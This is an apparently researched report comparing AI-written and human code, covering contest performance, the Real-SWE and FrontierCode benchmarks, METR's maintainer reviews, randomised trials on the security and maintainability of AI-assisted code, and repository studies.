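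Programming contests suit models partly because the problem statements are complete, so a model doesn't have to guess what anyone wants or learn the habits of an existing codebase. The programs are also short. One experienced competitor said AtCoder's problems require a lot of thought but relatively little code.

Contests also provide instant checking. Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI's models could run their code at the ICPC, though without internet access. At the IOI, a submission earns points for each part of the problem that it solves. Nvidia's system generated up to 200 programs per problem, submitted 10 that differed from one another, and used their scores to guide the next 200. It did this for four rounds, then generated 1,000 programs in the last round. Feedback raised an earlier version's score on the 2025 problems from 304 points with a single attempt to 502 after five rounds.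 A gold medal required 438.3 points.

### Ten tasks from private company code

Programmers at work rarely write instructions as complete as those in a contest problem. *RealSWE* (Lee, 2026) found that 88% of real requests to coding agents gave only a problem statement, sometimes with a little context, compared with 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Pro. Rewriting the benchmark tasks to resemble real requests lowered the success rates of seven models by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Stating the desired behaviour and the reason for the change made a significant difference, while casual wording had little effect.

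Real-SWE, a separate benchmark with a similar name, uses both private code and brief requests. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from production codebases that the company licensed from other firms, including a financial service and an events app with more than 200,000 users. Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and scaffold, with eight attempts per task. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol lowest, at 16.2%.

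In one task, a billing service is issuing every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Some customers are exempt regardless of what the business does. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent's code must report the problem and still issue the invoice. Once a customer has paid, the code must file the sale with the tax service under the invoice number. The agent has to work out from the codebase and the connected services where each rule belongs, and calculating the tax correctly is only a small part of the request.

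The results are a useful warning against judging models by contests, but ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate. Out of 80 attempts each, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 and GPT-6 Astra, in second place, in 27. Always solving a single task adds ten percentage points to a model's score. If Real-SWE had the same share of broken tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, three of the ten would be faulty, which could account for a good part of the failures.

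Specific Labs also has a commercial interest in the result, because its licensed codebases are worth more if models that do well on public benchmarks fail on private code. The leaderboard has no human entries, and an engineer new to one of these companies might also miss rules that its staff know.

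## Maintainers judging whether AI code is fit to merge

Maintainers may send back code that passes every test, for example because it duplicates an existing helper or would be awkward to extend. Two organisations have measured how well AI code meets this stricter standard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had maintainers review AI-written changes themselves. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had maintainers turn their standards into grading criteria, which it then applied automatically.

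### 296 AI changes and 47 human ones

In March 2026 METR published a study with four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The AI-generated code changes came from earlier Epoch AI runs of five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

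METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project, restored to its state when the issue was open. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub as they would any pull request, and either accepted it or asked for changes. They reviewed 296 AI changes and 47 reference patches, and METR did not tell them which were which. They saw several solutions to the same issue, which could have made them harsher or more lenient over time, but METR found no sign of this.

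Some details of the study favoured the AI. METR removed debugging files the agents had left behind, and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, though they knew the changes had passed a set of tests.

Of the 296 AI changes, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. The main analysis counted every change that failed the tests as a rejection, which would be unfair if good code often failed them. METR therefore had the maintainers review the 31 failed changes too, and found a valid fix for only one of the 27 issues involved. OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests much more often, but it covered only tasks that o3 had trouble solving.

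### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference patches, although their projects had merged all of them. On average they rated the reference patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were over finishing touches on which maintainers disagree.

If reviewers reject a third of the accepted human work, a model's raw acceptance rate makes it look worse than it is. METR corrects for this by dividing by the human rate. For a model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time:

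adjusted score = 34% ÷ 68% = 50%

The 50% means that the maintainers accept the model's attempts half as often as they accept the reference patches, not that they accept half of the attempts. Test scores need no adjustment relative to the reference patches, because every reference patch passes the tests.

After this adjustment, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. Together the two gaps imply these approximate averages for the five models:

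| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference patches | 100% | 68% |
| AI attempts | 58% | 23% |
| AI attempts, adjusted | 58% | 33% |

The maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human changes. According to METR, the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing AI changes, even after the adjustment.

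The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, and the published error margins leave this uncertainty out. Recalculating the gap gives about 16 points at 55% and about 29 points at 80%. The tests clearly overstated how much of the code was ready to merge, but the standard error greatly understates the uncertainty about how much.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the reference patches met this standard. The models' adjusted scores were again about half their test scores, so small disagreements over style cannot explain the whole gap.

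### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The change might fail to fix the issue, break other code, or work but be poor code, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its code passed and still did not solve the problem.
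- Claude Opus 4 had hardly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, many of its failures were now only about code quality, where the older model had failed the tests outright.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.
- GPT-5 was considerably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

Maintainers found functional faults in code that had passed the tests, which suggests weak tests as well as errors by the model. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments is therefore partly due to incorrect code, not only to poor code quality.

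METR also expressed the gap as a difference in task length. For a given model, it estimated how long a person needs for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. One estimate counted a task as completed when the tests passed, and the other when a maintainer accepted the change.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Task length, by tests | Task length, by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
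| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual figures are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks, so METR had to extrapolate beyond the data. The large difference between the last two columns is reliable, and it suggests caution about claims that models can now do many-hour tasks, at least where an automatic check decides whether a task is done.

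### Whether the gap is growing

Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Researchers normally want an estimate to be about twice its standard error before they treat it as more than chance, so the difference may not be a dependable trend. If it is, benchmarks are becoming less informative about useful code.

The trend also depends on which models and projects are included. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Test scores rose over 20 points a year faster than acceptance for Sphinx and pytest, but acceptance rose faster for scikit-learn. Each of these trends is fitted to at most five models. The gap in level between test scores and acceptance appeared in all three projects,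 from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

### One attempt and no review comments

The agents in this study had one attempt and saw no review comments, whereas human contributors can usually revise a change and resubmit it. METR therefore says that the study does not compare people and AI under equal conditions or show that the models are unable to write mergeable code. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style and project conventions.

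The reviewers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since these were already part of their projects, or guessed which changes AI had written. The newest model in the study was more than a year old by late 2026.

In an earlier comparison, METR staff reviewed one model's solutions to 18 tasks themselves. The human solutions to those tasks changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench study. The results of the two studies are not comparable. The maintainers in the later study were mostly judging small repairs, and larger changes involve more design decisions, which give a reviewer more to object to.

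### FrontierCode

Reviews by maintainers are slow, expensive and hard to repeat for each new model. Cognition released FrontierCode in June 2026 to record maintainers' judgement once and reuse it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each one.

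An agent receives the project's general guidelines on testing and style and a short task description, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The maintainer who wrote the task also wrote its rubric, a list of weighted criteria for grading the solution (AI developers also use rubrics to train models). Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero because the maintainer would refuse the change. The other criteria, such as readability, raise or lower the score of solutions that pass every blocker.

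| What the rubric checks | How | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Run the maintainer's tests | All of them pass |
| Nothing else breaks, and the code follows the formatting rules | Run the project's own commands | No errors |
| The agent's own tests are useful | Run them on the old code | They fail |
| The change stays within its scope | Check which files changed and by how much | Within the maintainer's limits |
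| The code is readable and fits the project | A language model compares it with a written criterion | The model's mark is high enough |

The third check is a simple way to detect tests that would pass even without the repair. Suppose an agent has to repair the `find_user` function from the first section, which crashes on `o'brien@example.com`. A test that looks up `ada@example.com` passes on both the broken and the repaired function, so it gives no evidence of a repair. A test that looks up the address with the apostrophe fails on the old code, as it should. The agents whose work METR's maintainers reviewed did not have to write tests.

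The scope check rejects changes that do too much. A maintainer can list the files that an agent may edit, cap the number of changed lines, and have a language model check that the edits stay inside a particular function. An agent that fixes a bug and also reorganises three neighbouring files fails the check, even if everything still works, because someone would have to review the extra code.

Detailed criteria can easily become too strict, as when SWE-bench's hidden tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. FrontierCode handles this by having a language model adapt the tests to the agent's names and wording before they run. The task authors also had to write a valid solution quite different from their own and check that it passed, then try, as a lazy programmer might, to get a wrong solution past the rubric. Finally, they wrote four solutions of varying quality to check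 that the scores spread out sensibly.

Lu and colleagues report that their benchmark has 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro. In one place they apply this figure only to wrong solutions that pass, and in another they also include correct solutions that fail. Cognition made the measurement itself, and outsiders cannot repeat it because the company keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination.

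### A warning function that works but has a bad design

One task involves a C++ program for working with JSON schemas, which describe the expected structure of data files. The code prints warnings in many places and repeats the text "warning:" in each one. The agent must create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds this text and sends the message to standard error, the output channel for errors and warnings, and then use it for every warning in the codebase.

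Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function. With the text of the message shortened, that looks like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the schema identifiers.\n"
              << "Very few users need to do this.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something closer to this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the schema identifiers.\n";
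std::cerr << "Very few users need to do this.\n";
```

In C++, `<<` sends text to an output channel, and `std::cerr` is standard error. `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to standard error too, so both versions print the same thing, and any test of the program's output would give the same result for both.

The two versions behave differently if the maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to save warnings in a file. With the first version, that one edit moves every warning to the file. With the second, the first line of the message goes to the file, but the second line still appears on the screen. She then has to find every place where a warning continues through `std::cerr`, and nothing in the code marks these as parts of warnings. The task was meant to put all warnings under the control of one function, and Claude's version only partly does that.

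The rubric treats this as a blocker, so Claude's solutions scored zero. That is harsh in one respect, because in an ordinary review the maintainer would leave a one-line comment and the agent could fix the code in seconds. Like METR's study, the LOG_WARNING result is limited because the agent had no chance to respond to a reviewer. However, the maintainer would first have to notice the problem in code that appears to work, and then spend time writing the comment.

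### A score that is not a merge rate

FrontierCode gives each model a pass rate and a score. The pass rate is the share of attempts that clear every blocker. The score, which appears in most headlines, also counts how well the passing solutions did on the rest of the rubric. Cognition runs each model five times per task, averages the results, and reports those from the model's best reasoning setting.

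Two invented models that each make 100 attempts show why the numbers differ:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that clear every blocker | 60 | 50 |
| Average rubric mark on those attempts | 80% | 96% |
| Score | 48% | 48% |

Models A and B have the same score, but A's code is acceptable more often, while B's acceptable code is better. No solution can earn more than full marks, so the score can never be higher than the pass rate.

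Press reports blur this distinction. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, describes FrontierCode 2.0 as a test of whether a change is good enough to merge and then gives Claude Fable 5.2's result as 49.1%. The share of the model's attempts that cleared the blockers was at least 49.1% and probably higher, but many readers will conclude that a maintainer would merge 49% of its changes. Even the pass rate is only a prediction of what maintainers would merge, because no maintainer reads the individual solutions.

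Scores also depend on which tasks they cover. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led every other model on all 150 tasks (51.8%), the hardest 100 (34.3%) and the hardest 50 (13.4%). The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that 13.4% with the 29.3% Claude Fable 5 scored the same month, so the best result on the hardest tasks more than doubled within weeks.

### FrontierCode 2.0 and unstated requirements

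Cognition revised the benchmark and then replaced it in October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives eight models' scores on the new version and on the 100 hardest tasks of version 1.1.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% |
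| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

Scores from different versions are not comparable. The tasks in version 2.0 come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers than those in version 1.1, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that version 1.1 also differs from the original, because its graders give zero to runs that looked up the solution on the internet. Comparing Opus 5.5's 45.5% with the 34.3% that Opus 4.8 scored on the June version therefore cannot show whether models have improved. Models can be compared fairly within version 2.0, which separates the leaders from the rest far more clearly than version 1.1 did.

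Fable 5.2 took the lead on 9 November with 49.1%, in a comparison that Anthropic published with the model. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%, though it ran at a medium reasoning setting and Fable at a very high one. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "high" setting and $44.70 at its maximum, where it scored lower than at the setting just below. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost.

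Cognition argues that models have become very good at following long, careful instructions, and that their remaining weakness is working out what nobody wrote down. It contrasts its own tasks with one from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, which asks for a faster version of part of a Python library. That task lists the features the agent can leave out, explains how the new code must treat unusual inputs, and requires it to run 5,000 times as fast as the original. Maintainers' requests are normally much vaguer, and they expect contributors to know that new code should reuse the project's existing functions and follow its conventions, and that a test should be able to catch a bug.

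Many of the new blockers cover what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning requirements that an agent could infer from the request and the codebase. One example is a bug that occurs in two places when the request mentions only one. If a user reports that `find_user` crashes on an address with an apostrophe, a careful engineer would also look for other functions that build their queries the same way. An agent that repairs only `find_user` does what the user asked but leaves the same vulnerability in any others.

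The drop in scores from version 1.1 to 2.0 is weak evidence for this argument, because the tasks also became larger and came from different projects. Lee's experiment with rewritten requests is stronger evidence, because the tasks stayed the same and success rates still fell. But Lee scored solutions by tests, which cannot detect an ignored convention or a copied helper function, so incomplete requests may well do more harm than the experiment measured.

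### No human score to compare with

FrontierCode does not show whether people would do better, because Cognition publishes no score for human contributors. The human code that projects merged is not a safe substitute, because reviewers kept finding problems in it. The reference solution therefore differs from the merged change in 80% of version 2.0 tasks, up from 60% in version 1.0. In one case, an automated audit found a vulnerability in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the project's maintainers.

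Some of the original human changes might therefore fail the rubric. The reviewers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the merged human changes, and FrontierCode's rubrics may be stricter, because the people who wrote them had over 40 hours per task to think of things to check. A competent contributor with one attempt and a two-sentence request would surely score less than 100%, but nobody knows whether the score would be 90% or 50%. If it were 50%, the best models would already match human contributors.

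There is some evidence against that possibility outside FrontierCode. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. However, Epoch AI's research work may have little in common with maintaining a large codebase.

Cognition also has commercial interests in these results. It sells Devin and trains its own coding model, SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises a score on FrontierCode 1.1 within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's at a much lower price. Silas Alberti, one of the benchmark's authors, praised Claude Fable 5 in a customer story on Anthropic's website, *Working at the frontier* (2026). A company in this position could unintentionally favour its own model or its suppliers' models through its choice of tasks and criteria. SWE-2 ranked third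 of the eight models on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0, so there is little sign in the published scores that Cognition favoured its own model.

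## Randomised experiments with programmers

FrontierCode has no human scores to compare with the models' scores. Randomised experiments provide a comparison by giving programmers the same task and randomly assigning some of them an AI assistant. Programmers who choose to use AI may be less experienced, keener on new tools or working on easier projects, any of which could affect the quality of their code. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if their code differs by more than chance would explain, the assistant is the likely cause.

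These experiments measure the work of programmers who have an AI assistant, so the results don't apply to code that an agent writes alone. Most are also small. In a group of 14 people, one person's result changes a percentage by about seven points.

### Security with the first assistants

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, gave 58 computer science students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C. Half the students received suggestions from an early version of OpenAI's Codex as they typed. Three researchers then read the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from, and recorded every security flaw they found. They counted a flaw as severe if its type was on a public list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses.

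A small experiment that finds no difference may simply have too few people to detect one. Sandoval and colleagues therefore used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out harm above a chosen limit. They set the limit at 10%, so if the unassisted students made 10 severe flaws per 1,000 lines, the test would check whether the data rule out more than 11 for the assisted students. The assisted group passed this test on the functions that compiled (p = 0.04) and narrowly missed on those that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The p-value here is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the assisted group if its rate of severe flaws were really 10% higher, and researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05.

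The assisted students averaged 2.21 severe flaws per function that compiled, slightly more than the 2.09 for the other students. They also finished more functions, 204 against 139, so they submitted more flaws in total. The model's accepted suggestions made up 34% of the assisted students' lines and contained 36% of their flaws, so its code was about as risky as the code they wrote themselves.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, reached a more worrying result with a later Codex model. They gave 47 people, 85% of them students, up to two hours for several short security-related tasks. The 33 people in the AI group could ask the model for code and copy it, while the other 14 had only the internet. The table shows how many wrote a fully secure solution to each of the five tasks analysed.

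| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a person to a database table (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, it is easy to make the same SQL injection mistake as in `find_user`. In the AI group, 36% of participants made it, compared with only one of the 14 people without AI.

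The overall result is weaker than these percentages suggest. When Perry and colleagues adjusted for security training, programming experience and student status, the assistant's effect across all tasks fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The effect was not significant for any single task either, after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Professionals with newer assistants

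Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested 44 professional Java developers. Each attempted one task with GitHub Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different task without AI. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and everyone succeeded. The harder one was to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail account through OAuth, which grants a program access without giving it the user's password. On this task, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program with Copilot, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 without it, in 62 minutes.

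Security did not improve in the same way. Every solution the researchers analysed had at least one flaw, although the developers knew that security counted. In the connection task, 18 of the 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of the 22 without it wrote programs that allowed outdated, breakable versions of the encryption protocol. Nobody in either group made the program check that the server's name matched its certificate, which proves the server's identity.

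The OAuth comparison probably favours the unassisted developers. Mousavi and colleagues checked security only in programs that worked or needed minor repairs, and more of the unassisted developers failed to produce one. Those who succeeded were probably the more skilled members of their group, so the two sets of programs no longer came from similarly skilled developers.

Some of the flaws remained because nobody asked Copilot about them. Only two developers deliberately raised security. The researchers later reopened 38 of the chat sessions and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated encryption and 42% of the missing name checks, but left several OAuth flaws untouched.

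Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, also found no significant difference in security. Their 159 developers built a small website in Python with accounts, passwords and a list of links, using either no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Two researchers scored each website from 0 to 5 on common vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and badly stored passwords. More experienced programmers wrote significantly more secure code, and Gemini did not make up for a lack of experience. With 53 people in each group, the experiment could detect a medium-sized effect but might well miss a small one.

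### Confidence in insecure code

On all five tasks in Perry's experiment, participants with the AI assistant rated their answers as more secure than participants without it rated theirs. Within the AI group, those who trusted the assistant more tended to do worse. On the file task, participants who wrote insecure solutions rated their trust in the AI's security at 4.0 out of 5 on average, against 1.5 for those who wrote secure ones. Most participants who reached a secure answer had heavily edited the model's code, and 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the model had produced.

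Professionals misjudge their code without AI as well. After the connection task, only one of Mousavi's 22 Copilot users and three of the 22 unassisted developers reported that their solution was insecure. After the OAuth task, two Copilot users and five unassisted developers did. The gap between the groups was not significant, so an assistant may add to programmers' existing confidence but does not create all of it. Developers can also misjudge their speed. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes an earlier METR trial in which developers thought AI had made them 20% more productive but in fact took 19% longer.

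### Correctness and readability in GitHub's own trial

The most favourable results come from GitHub, which sells Copilot. It asked 202 developers with at least five years of Python experience to write part of a web server for restaurant reviews, and gave 104 of them Copilot. Those with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten of GitHub's tests. The original figure was 56% (Visual Studio Magazine, 2024), but GitHub lowered it after removing an invalid submission. The increase is relative, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 31%, for example, or from 60% to 92%.

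GitHub then asked 25 of the developers who had passed every test to review anonymous submissions. They counted "code errors", which GitHub defined as faults that make code harder to read, such as unclear names and repeated code. Submissions written with Copilot averaged 4.63 of these, compared with 5.35 for the others. Reviewers also rated the Copilot code 2.5% to 4.2% higher on readability, reliability, maintainability and conciseness, and were 5% more likely to approve it.

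These differences are small, and the selection of submissions is a problem. GitHub reports 1,293 reviews, with at least ten for each submission reviewed, so reviewers covered at most 129 of the 202 submissions. GitHub does not explain how it chose them. If it chose only working programs, for example, the comparison would lose the benefit of random assignment.

Larger trials inside companies have mostly measured output. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week. The only measure of quality was how often the software built successfully. That rate fell significantly at Accenture, but there was no difference when the three companies were combined.

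### A second programmer extends the code

Borg and colleagues tested maintainability directly by having other people extend the code. In late 2024, programmers added a feature to a Java website for finding recipes, producing 39 solutions with AI and 37 without. Another 75 programmers then each received one of these solutions at random and added a further feature without using AI. About 95% of the participants were professionals.

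| Result for the second programmer | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Lines covered by tests (median) | 70% | 70% |
| Self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The quality score is CodeHealth, a product of CodeScene, where Borg works. It lowers a file's score for patterns such as long or deeply nested functions. The timings are uncertain because almost half the participants took breaks, and the researchers often had to rely on participants' estimates. The data are consistent with AI-assisted code saving the second programmer up to 90 minutes or adding up to 38.

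The experiment could have detected a large maintenance penalty but might have missed a moderate one. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With the 75 they had, the chance was 57%, and for a small effect it was 17%.

Random assignment also covered only the second stage. In the first, people used AI if they already liked working with it, and this group had fewer advanced Java programmers. Borg and colleagues adjusted for Java skill in part of their analysis, but differences between the two groups of programmers may still have affected their code.

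The small project may have hidden some problems too. The website had about 2,500 lines of code, and the second programmers typically added fewer than 100. A duplicated helper like the one in `find_user` causes problems when someone changes one copy months later without knowing about the other, which is unlikely to happen in a single short task. The experiment found mixed differences in structure. Programmers extending AI-assisted code were more likely to make a complicated function worse (55% against 31%), but also more likely to remove one (20% against 9%).

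### Why the results differ

Perry's mostly student participants wrote less secure code with AI, while the professionals studied by Mousavi and Jost did about equally well with and without it. Skill probably explains part of the difference. In Perry's database task, people with security training copied 7% of the model's outputs, while people without it copied 25%. But Sandoval's participants were also students, and AI did little harm to their code, so the tasks must matter too.

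Several of Perry's tasks have an unsafe answer that is common in public code, so a model is likely to suggest it. Perry's C task showed no clear harm, but the model often answered in JavaScript or Go instead, and nobody copied its code directly. Sandoval's students did use suggestions in C. Many of the flaws in their code were missing checks, which the students also left out when they wrote the code themselves.

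Task difficulty affects how much an assistant can improve correctness. All the developers in Mousavi's study completed the easier task, so Copilot could only make them faster. On the harder task, it doubled the number who succeeded.

In Perry's study, the group using Codex was correct less often than the control group on the encryption, signing and database tasks. Copilot with GPT-4o produced a large gain in correctness, and the security penalty was no longer visible. The participants and tasks also differed, so this is only suggestive evidence that newer models have closed the security gap.

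Only the programmer had to check the code before the researchers measured its security. At a company, a reviewer might have caught the SQL injection before release. How often people check AI-generated code also varies a lot. In the survey reported in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), about 45% of professional developers said they always check it before using it, and the only people who reported never checking it were not developers. An experiment with careful professionals is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a beginner publishes the same model's output without reading it.

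### Coding agents and the shortage of control groups

Nearly all of these trials tested assistants that complete code or answer questions in a chat. Few randomised experiments have measured the defects, readability or later repair of code that people write with current coding agents. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that agents made people more productive but harmed their understanding. A programmer who doesn't understand a change will find it harder to repair, but this finding doesn't measure the code itself.

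One reason for the shortage is that some developers no longer want to work without AI. METR (2026) began an experiment in August 2025 that randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task that developers submitted from their own open-source projects. It collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, but concluded that the data were unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

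Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, and another finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Random assignment cannot correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. METR was measuring speed, but the same problem would affect a study of quality, because AI code would look worse than it normally is if developers withheld the tasks that agents do best.

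Other researchers have also had to work around programmers' reluctance to work without AI. Borg and colleagues let people who preferred AI use it in the first stage, partly to keep them from breaking the rules. One participant in Jost's pilot quit after learning they would have to work without AI, so the researchers hid the purpose of the main study. Even so, they had to exclude seven people from the group without AI for using it. Excluding people after assignment can make the groups less alike, because rule-breakers may differ from everyone else.

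Some researchers avoid the need for human volunteers by using an agent as the second programmer. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) introduced CodeThread, in which an agent builds on either a human's change or another agent's change to the same project. Its results suggest that agent code creates maintenance work that grows as others reuse or extend it. However, this design measures how easily an agent can extend the code, and a person might struggle with different things.

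*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) followed 100 sequences of three changes in 50 Python projects. Agents did worse on later changes when they continued from their own earlier work than when they continued from the developers' code, but not when that earlier work had passed all its tests. So over three changes, this disadvantage seems to come mainly from faults the agents had already introduced. The tests may also explain part of it, since 26% of the inherited failures involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, and some tests expected the names that the human developers had chosen.

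## AI-written code in real repositories and companies

Randomised experiments provide little evidence about current coding agents, partly because many developers no longer want to work without them. Researchers can instead study merged code and follow it for months to see what happens to it. But nobody assigned AI use at random, so any difference from human code may come from the tasks, the programmers or the reviewers. Researchers also have to work out which code AI wrote.

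### How researchers find AI code

Most projects keep their history in Git, which stores each change as a commit with an author, a date and a message. Some coding agents commit under their own accounts, and others add a "Co-authored-by" line to the message. When a commit has neither, researchers look for other traces of AI use.

| Evidence of AI | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| An agent's account or a "Co-authored-by" line | Misses unsigned AI code, and counts human edits in the same commit as AI work |
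| A comment such as "generated by ChatGPT" | Misses code without a comment, and may describe only part of a file |
| A settings file for an AI tool | Shows that somebody tried the tool, but not which code it wrote |
| A classifier that recognises AI style | Can mistake tidy human code for AI code, and miss AI code that people have edited |

Commit signatures are a more reliable way to identify AI-written code than text searches, which need much more checking. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) checked 100 signed commits by hand and confirmed AI involvement in all 99 that were still online. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) searched for commit messages that blamed a problem on AI, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". Only 230 of the 914 matches were genuine. Some of the others fixed problems that an AI reviewer had reported.

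A classifier that detects AI-written code is a poor basis for comparing its quality with that of human code. If the classifier recognises AI code by its short, regular functions, researchers who use its labels will find that AI code has short, regular functions.

It is harder to be sure that code is human, because most AI help leaves no trace. Random mislabelling makes the two kinds of code look more alike than they are. Suppose human code has 10 findings per 1,000 lines and AI code has 20. If AI wrote a third of the code labelled human, the measured human rate is 13.3, and AI code appears to have 1.5 times as many findings instead of twice as many.

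### AI and human functions from the same project

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by taking their human code from before each project's first known AI commit. They searched GitHub for comments crediting any of 11 AI tools, removed irrelevant matches, and identified the function or file each comment described. In a manual check, 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files were correctly labelled.

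They then matched each piece of AI code with up to two pieces of human code from the same project, in the same language and of similar length, preferably from the same folder. This gave 36,855 AI-written and 65,391 human-written functions and other short pieces of code. They also compared whole files. CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, produced the alerts in this table.

| | AI code | Human code |
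|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alerts per 1,000 lines | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| High-severity alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Duplicated lines | 14.3% | 27.6% |

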